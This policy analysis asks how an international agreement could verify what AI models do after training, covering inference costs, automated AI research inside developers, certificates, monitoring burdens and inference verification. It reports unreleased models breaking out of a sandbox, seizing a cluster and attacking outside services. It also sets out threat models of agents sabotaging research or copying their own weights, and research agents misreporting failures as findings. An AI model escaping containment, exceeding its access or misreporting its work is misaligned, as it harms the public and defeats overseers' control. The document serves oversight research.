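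In later work he is more pessimistic about cost. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so the gains bring larger inference bills. He also estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take two successive hundredfold increases in reinforcement learning, or a factor of 10,000.

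Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden may not last. It accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI also distrusts the figure of 10,000, which rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods could also change the slope, and in one study a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

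*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) supports Epoch AI on the trend. It draws on a large set of benchmark prices and finds that the cost of a given score had fallen remarkably fast. But benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models, as Epoch AI admits, because distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that the cost per task can rise simply because models are taking on bigger tasks. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research estimates that the longest tasks frontier models complete half the time cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and that this share has not risen as models improved.

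At Epoch AI's rates, Ord's $10,000 hour would cost $1 after four to six years. Falling prices probably matter more for the spread of a capability than for its first use. A developer that already owns the chips can afford to run its newest model at great length on a few valuable problems long before most customers can, and improving the next model is an obvious choice. As prices fall, outsiders can apply the same amount of reasoning to models that were never above a training threshold.

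### Two hundred thousand agents

The invented facility has 100,000 chips and a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. Producing a token takes about 2 × parameters FLOP, a third of the training figure, because the weights need no correction. With 500 billion active parameters, that is

2 × (5 × 10^11) = 10^12 FLOP per token.

Chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so assume 10% of the peak, or 10^19 FLOP per second. Then

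10^19 / 10^12 = 10^7 tokens per second,

and 10 million tokens a second is enough for 200,000 agents producing 50 tokens a second each.

Speed matters as much as the number of copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes an older estimate that OpenAI could run something like 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words a second. At about that speed, the invented facility could run some 750,000. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees, so 200,000 agents would work as many hours as roughly 840,000 people. How much useful research they did would also depend on how much reasoning each task needed. If each task needed 100 times more reasoning, they would finish only as many tasks as 2,000 agents could without it.

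Even at 10% of the peak, 200,000 is an upper bound on how many agents could work at once, because it accounts only for arithmetic and agents also need memory. While a model works through a long record, the chips store intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that they don't have to process the whole record again at each step. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and half of it holds weights, the site has 4 million gigabytes for caches. With 100 kilobytes per token, an agent with a record of 262,000 tokens takes up 26 gigabytes, and about 150,000 agents fit. With 500 kilobytes per token, only about 30,000 do. Both figures are plausible, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) stresses how widely the balance between computation and memory varies from one agent system to another.

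Epoch AI's recent estimates take memory into account. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) work from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use, instead of total FLOP. In Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grows 4.6 times, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grows 2.6 times. The 4.6 figure is modelled, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, adds that one of Nvidia's newest chips achieved only about half the predicted throughput in a test with a real model.

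The calculation counts all 10 million tokens a second as writing, but research agents also have to read code, error messages and papers. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens are reread from a cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Rereading takes little arithmetic but occupies memory, while new text needs the full computation. If an agent read three new tokens for each one it wrote, and reading were no more efficient than writing, the site could support 50,000 agents. In practice it could support more, because chips can process many input tokens at once.

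Finally, AI research needs chips for experiments. If the owner used the whole site to run 200,000 agents, no chips would be left for the experiments they proposed. If a third of the chips ran agents and the rest ran experiments, the arithmetic limit alone would allow about 67,000 agents, each with one chip for experiments. Rank and colleagues gave their agents one chip each to train very small models. Experiments on models near the size of the certified one would each need thousands of chips, so most of the agents would be waiting for chips.

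These limits rule out the largest numbers, but a research group doesn't have to be large. The same split on 1% of the site, or 1,000 chips, would support up to 667 agents with a chip each. The other 99% could keep serving customers with the same weights.

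## How much AI research do models already do inside their developers?

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. On the invented facility, that many agents with long records would occupy between a fifth of the chips and all of them, depending on how much memory each record needed. Anthropic disclosed the number in September, along with an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. OpenAI had published its own measurements eleven days earlier. Two of the largest developers therefore already routinely use their models for AI research, a change of use that a training inspection would miss. It is much less clear how far the models can do research without people, or how much they speed it up.

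### Anthropic's index

The index builds on work by Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Epoch AI calls the list its best first attempt. On Anthropic's scale, AL0 means that AI has no part in a task. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In the earlier example of making a training program run 10% faster, a researcher would state the goal, leave the agent to its forty rounds of edits and tests, and check the result. At AL5, the AI finds the problem and develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involved.

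Anthropic applied the scale to internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in August, so collaboration alone accounted for about two-thirds. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

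The jump from 1% to 26% in about half a year may exaggerate the change in people's daily work. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all to that level at once. It is also hard to know how well a Claude model can judge from a Slack thread whether Claude led a piece of work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees, so outsiders may eventually be able to check.

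Even a perfectly accurate index would not give the effect on speed. Suppose a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. By Amdahl's law, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all, and nothing else changed, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, the remaining time would be 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 of the original, and the work would go about 2.4 times as fast. Both calculations assume that the shares reflect working time and that the steps follow one another. The index figures are therefore consistent with either a modest or a substantial speedup. The steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a limit at Anthropic, where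 human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

Some of this automated research concerns safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the part that AI carried out. According to The Business Times, Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher. An agreement that banned all automated AI research would also stop this safety work.

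### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. It uses the term for a system that people can assign clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In Anthropic's terms, an intern could be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely someone had to direct it.

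By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting every eight hours of agent running time as a workday, even if the agent's approach failed. Before June, the ratio was below 1. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace.

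OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The rates also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which might have gone worse than the rest.

The kind of work agents did also changed. In January, they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, their output included much more technical help and monitoring of training runs, though high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction probably understates their part in planning, because a decision takes fewer words than the code that implements it. Staff behavior provides some evidence of the change. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers whose experiments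 had gone wrong, and one team stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had grown too.

Anthropic's percentages and OpenAI's workdays don't show which company has automated more. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its usage figures leave out some of the tools these people use. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measurements. The results would be comparable only if the companies also agreed on what counts as research and who does the rating.

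### Research without a human in charge

People choose the questions that agents in these companies work on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent could answer a research question on its own. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it normally handles. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. It ran in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, and the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as conference reviewers.

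The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The research team stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis et al. had surveyed their colleagues beforehand, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

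The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Nearly all the same failures appeared when the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

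Two papers are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but their complaints were basic enough that bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections.

These failures matter more if AI progress relies heavily on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much it does. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again. If so, agents that can only do the engineering would still contribute a great deal, as long as people chose the questions and recognised the dead ends.

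Anthropic also has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step in a research session than the human researcher had in 64% of cases, compared with about half for the company's late-2025 models. But choosing the next step is a narrower skill than recognising that a whole approach has failed, which the agents in the NeurIPS test were especially bad at.

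### Whether progress is accelerating

The highest estimates of how much AI speeds up work come from developers' own staff. Anthropic's research staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain from using Mythos Preview in a survey for its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The amount of code each engineer merged per day also rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, got estimates of 1.4 to 2 times from a wider group of technical workers.

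In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR is sceptical of such surveys because respondents find it hard to judge their own gains. But METR also thinks that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI substantially speeds up research before automating all of it. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not assess Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This is compatible with the index, since the lower of the two speedups calculated above is well short of a doubling.

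Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the process could sustain itself. Better models help researchers to find better algorithms, which produce better models, and so on. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff or computing. In their model, that happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

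return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the last quantity at about 6.5. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

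To see how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher. If productivity really quadrupled over those 16 points, the gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. To meet the threshold over the same range, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

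Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and people's work is only one input to research, so the real gain per point was probably below 9%. But that figure is an average over a long period, and they believe the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had increased 100-fold in six months.

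The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but they also list a tenfold estimate. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If research effort is now growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. The calculation is a reasonable argument that the loop was not sustaining itself over those months, but it can't establish how far the loop is from doing so. Developers could narrow the range by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the inference share.

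Better agents also might not remove some limits. Algorithmic improvements may need larger training runs to be useful, and testing more research ideas may require more chips. The gains could be confined to work that a computer can check, such as making a training program faster, with little effect on other abilities. However, a loop that falls well short of sustaining itself could still matter for an agreement that limits AI development, because a state that doubled its research speed would gain on its rivals even if its research sped up no further.

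Experts disagree about how far AI research could be automated, according to *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a forecasting study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts answer different questions, and the gap between them is also partly due to the nine months of rapid progress that separate them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn,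 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the acceleration to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### The same models inside and outside

Much of this work uses models that customers can buy, or closely related ones. In the NeurIPS test, an outside team used a commercial Claude model to do all the engineering for two AI research projects. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month, so it had probably used Sol to work on Luna before customers had access to Sol.

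Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, dated April 2026, includes the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, so they must have been using the model before then. gentic.news, which publishes machine-written summaries, dates a poll of 130 research staff to March. If that is right, the poll came between a few days and two months before the card, and internal use began even earlier. Anthropic gives no starting date in these accounts. Inspectors who waited for a product launch to examine the model would have missed at least that period of research use.

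Restricting one model may also move the work to others. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Similarly, if a rule named a single certified model, the research could continue on a closely related one.

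## Must verification cover what happens after training?

How easily research can move from one model to another matters only if an agreement has to control research, and it may not have to. Some people would limit only training, because they think a weak enough model is tolerable in any use. Others would require approval for every system before anyone runs it, and still others would restrict AI research but leave other uses alone. Critics of all such monitoring think the danger is too uncertain to justify the loss of privacy and secrecy and the growth in state power.

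### Limiting training alone

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to count. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) recommend governing computing power largely because it is feasible, in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. The computing power used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, so few organisations now own the hardware needed for a frontier run. The UN brief also predicts that AI will depend more on computing power as its abilities widen.

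Neither source claims that limits on training are sufficient. Such limits would be sufficient only if an agreement could keep every model too weak to do serious harm. Inspectors could then ignore inference, because it would not matter whether a customer or a researcher was using a model. Companies could keep their customers' data and most of their trade secrets private.

For this to work, the ceiling has to hold for whatever the owner can later make of the model. Take the hypothetical limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP again. Suppose that fine-tuning is worth five times the training compute, and that using ten times more inference is worth another three, the low end of the estimate Ord cites. If the two gains multiply, the improved model performs like one trained with 15 times the compute. To keep it below the intended level, inspectors would have to limit training to

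(5 × 10^26) / (5 × 3) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is less than a quarter of what the invented model used. The gains may overlap, and then a smaller margin would do. But the owner might also use far more than ten times the inference, or spend as much on later training as Cursor did, and the margin would have to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

A wide margin is workable for models far below the danger level. OpenAI tried to push gpt-oss up to the company's "High" threshold and failed, which is some evidence of that. Near the frontier, a margin wide enough to make a model safe in any use would probably rule out the model.

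The ceiling also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a year from now, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP to match with today's methods. If certified models speed up algorithmic research, the ceiling would lose its effect sooner, even if nobody exceeded it. Regulators could keep lowering it, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, and companies hold much of that evidence internally.

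Even a simple pause may need a rule about how models are used. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, begins with a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the ban by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would also stop them from running their own models for research.

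### Approving every system before it runs

Many safety policies rely on tests before a model's public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that such tests come too late. Testing cars before they are sold works because the main risk is to the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might secretly misuse the model, and a model acting as an agent might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines.

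METR still considers tests before release necessary, but wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well. It also recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training it, monitoring internal use and publishing the policies that govern both. Testing cannot remove every risk, because someone can steal a finished model as long as its weights exist, even if nobody is running it.

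An incident in July 2026 supports the argument about timing. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model at the time. A check on the stronger model at its launch would have come after the attack. But a rule requiring approval before use might not have prevented the attack either, because evaluators have to run a model to test it.

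METR does not propose that outsiders approve each system. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further than METR in its list of example rules for an agreement among the United States, China and other countries. Cankaya would have developers keep their models' written reasoning readable to human supervisors, suggests regular summits on AI safety, and includes a blacklist of uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. His examples of banned uses do not include AI research, though the parties could add it.

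Two of the rules directly concern changes after certification. One would require developers to register cryptographic fingerprints of their AI systems during and after training. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights, so a developer can register a model without revealing it. The rule covers every checkpoint, meaning each copy of the weights that a developer saves during training, and the training data used between checkpoints. If the owner of the invented facility saved a checkpoint every hour, the 43-day run would produce about a thousand. The rule also covers scaffolds and anything else used to run the model or improve its performance.

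Developers could then run only systems on an approved list, even for internal use. Cankaya suggests a system might qualify by passing a standard set of evaluations, which the parties would update as testing improved. Ten hours of fine-tuning would produce a model with a new fingerprint, and the owner would need approval before using it. The same would apply to a new scaffold.

Cankaya points out that checking whether a system is on the list is mechanical. People have to use judgement to decide whether to add a new model, or whether a model's output is evidence of forbidden use.

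### Certificates that expire

Under these rules, a certificate effectively expires when the owner modifies the system. Enforcing this is less intrusive than permanent monitoring, because inspectors only have to confirm that the running system is the one they approved. If a technical check can do this, surprise visits might be enough. But permanent monitoring tracks what the system does, so it can also reveal that the system is being used for a new purpose even if none of its files have changed.

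Deciding what counts as a modification can be hard. If Cursor needed approval for three Composer releases a day, inspectors would have to make more than a thousand decisions a year for one product. Counting only changes to the weights would leave out changes to scaffolds, but counting every scaffold change might include each note an agent writes for itself.

A workable certificate would probably remain valid after small changes and expire after large ones. The amount of further training is a poor way to tell them apart, since Davidson and colleagues found techniques that gave useful gains using less than 0.01% of the original compute. The invented facility could supply that much compute in about six minutes. New access, such as permission to read the next model's code or start jobs on a training cluster, may be a better basis for ending a certificate. The inspectors would need to see the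 developer's access records, but not the conversations.

A certificate could also expire after a fixed period, such as six months. Inspectors would then test the same weights again with the best scaffold available at the time. This would catch gains from new techniques, though up to six months late.

### Restricting AI research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

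The signatories asked for preparation, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also disagree about what should follow. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools won't become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

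IFP examined the letter's reasoning and turned it into a more specific policy. It found evidence that companies are moving towards full automation, but was less sure how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. IFP therefore does not recommend restricting research now.

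One proposal is for the government and companies to decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff from the risky work to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

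IFP also gives five tests for policies adopted in the meantime. The policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worth having even if the danger never arrives. They should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

A policy like this depends on knowing how the chips are used after training. Within one country, IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce it. Between countries, governments would currently need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, because the technology for narrower checks is immature. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Even by optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide are working on this technology.

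AI Futures Project suggests rules that a government could write today. One would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Another would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public would often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for that purpose. Under this rule, OpenAI's researchers could have used GPT-5.2 in October 2026, since it was available in December 2025, provided nobody had trained it further, but Anthropic's researchers could not have used Mythos Preview, whose system card dates from April 2026.

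Both rules require someone to decide what counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise it in records of a model's activity. It is much less confident that they could separate safety research from work on capabilities, since most projects will probably involve both. It would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety computing and most of the code. A company that used this computing to improve capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

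Fixing a billing page is clearly ordinary coding, and rewriting the learning algorithm for the next model is clearly AI research, but some work is harder to classify. If a model makes the company's inference software 20% faster, customers get cheaper service, and the same chips can also run 20% more research agents. An auditor could not tell from the code which purpose the company had in mind, and it may well have had both.

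The nine-month rule makes such cases less important, because a company unsure about a job can give it to an older model. Companies would not have that option under a complete ban on AI research by models, and each doubtful job would lead to a dispute.

Companies could also move research to an outside firm, which would use a company's model to generate training data or reinforcement learning rollouts and then sell the results back. The computing would look like service to a customer. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. The ban on training on customers' data, if applied to Cursor, would end its practice of training Composer on customers' interactions. It would not stop customers from doing their own AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues did with a commercial Claude model.

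### What monitoring would cost

Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, objects to the power that *AI 2040: Plan A* would give governments. In this AI Futures Project scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's data centres. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply, quotes him at length. Krier argues that the horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce, and that devices that record traffic in data centres would give governments another means of control. He describes the planned checks as "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". He would rely on trial and error and reserve precautions for a few risks such as biosecurity.

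Some supporters of regulating computing power share part of this worry. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which summarises a paper by 19 co-authors, warns that the tools for such regulation can also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A makes all use of computing visible to governments without settling how those governments would make decisions. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* is more concerned about companies, warning that developers who help governments manage frontier AI could end up defining the dangers and writing the rules.

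People who doubt the danger will find these burdens harder to justify. Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

Plan A replies that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the president can take over a company under the Defense Production Act. It argues that monitoring would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see in as well. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, compares its chip rules to those for addictive medicines. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government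 and accept inspections, and most people barely notice. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He also notes that OpenAI already monitors ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence.

Alexander's comparison works well for registering chips but much less well for monitoring what people do with them. A regulator can count pills without listening to patients talk to their doctors. The power to demand access also differs from constant recording, because someone must decide to use it, and others may notice and challenge that decision. Krier's objection is therefore strong against monitoring everyone's use of AI, but weaker against monitoring internal research at a handful of large developers, which need not involve customers' conversations.

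Secrecy would still be a problem there, because those developers' research clusters hold their most valuable weights and methods. Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could matter if a rival's machines examined them.

### Hidden chips

The expense of verification would be wasted if a developer could do the forbidden work at a site unknown to inspectors. IFP accepts that technical checks can work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. In an account of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. Hiding a large training run on consumer devices would be hard. Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1%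 of frontier scale.

One per cent of a country's chips could still be a lot. Suppose a country had 5 million chips like those in the invented facility and hid 50,000. By the earlier arithmetic, the hidden chips could run up to 100,000 agents, ignoring memory limits, or repeat the invented training run in about 87 days. Hidden chips are therefore as much a problem for limits on training as for limits on use. Monitoring the declared sites would still be worthwhile, because it would leave a cheating country with 50,000 chips for forbidden work instead of 5 million.

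Research is easier to hide than training because AI agents running on copies of the certified weights can do it at small, scattered sites. The results might be a few pages of code, which the developer could bring back and use in a permitted training run. Inspectors at the declared site would see an unusually efficient algorithm but have no record of the research behind it.

IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies look for foreign data centres and find out how their owners use them. The agencies would use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. Small research sites would be the hardest to find.

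## Can an outsider confirm which model a data centre is running?

Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Engineers are now building such tools. Some only distinguish training from inference, while others are meant to confirm that the running model is the approved one, a check that any rule on approved systems would need.

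### Telling training from inference

Training requires much more communication between chips than inference does. In base training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text, and each group calculates how the weights should change. The groups must combine their results before the next step. For the invented model, at one byte per weight, a full set of changes is at least 500 gigabytes. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the fast cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so sending the changes takes little more than a second.

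A rack doing inference mainly receives and sends text. The same article bases its estimate of the volume on Google, which was processing 480 trillion text tokens a month on chips equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s. At that rate, a rack of 100 such chips would handle about 6,000 tokens, or some 20 kilobytes, a second. Governments could disconnect the fast cables, or attach simple devices that cap each rack at 100 kilobytes a second, with little disruption to a text service, though video would need far more bandwidth. At that cap, transferring the invented model's 500 gigabytes would take 58 days. The article's author thinks either measure could be securely in place with a year's notice.

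A cap on communication holds back reinforcement learning much less than base training. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is producing rollouts, so its traffic is largely text going in and out. Only the chips that adjust the weights need to exchange large amounts of data.

For this reason the author concluded that early prototypes of inference verification would hardly slow training at all. Any one of three stronger checks would probably slow it substantially with today's algorithms:

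- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory;
- memory wipes every few minutes;
- recomputation strict enough to leave less than 0.01% of output traffic unexplained, compared with about 1% in current prototypes.

The author guessed that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that worked under such constraints, if they could find any. That estimate assumes people are doing the searching. If AI systems were already inventing training methods quickly, the author saw no fundamental reason why the checks would have to keep working.

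When the article first appeared, nobody had demonstrated any of the three measures at the required level. In a later note, after further thought and conversations, the author considered it feasible to develop them at short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months, with proof of memory and recomputation most likely to work. The original analysis took about a week, so both the early pessimism and the later optimism are informed guesses.

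Even a perfect test of this kind would pass a site running many research agents, so inspectors also need to know whether the inference traffic comes from the approved weights.

### Rerunning a sample

Recomputation can confirm which model a data centre is running. Inspectors already use it to check the invented facility's training run. To check a model in use, they can run the approved model on a recorded input and see whether it produces the recorded output.

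Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how rivals might check which model a data centre is running without revealing their secrets to each other. The owner first registers fingerprints of the approved weights and of the software that runs them. Network taps, devices that copy whatever passes along a cable, then record the traffic entering and leaving the servers. The owner keeps the recorded text, and the inspectors get only a signed fingerprint of each record, which would expose any later change.

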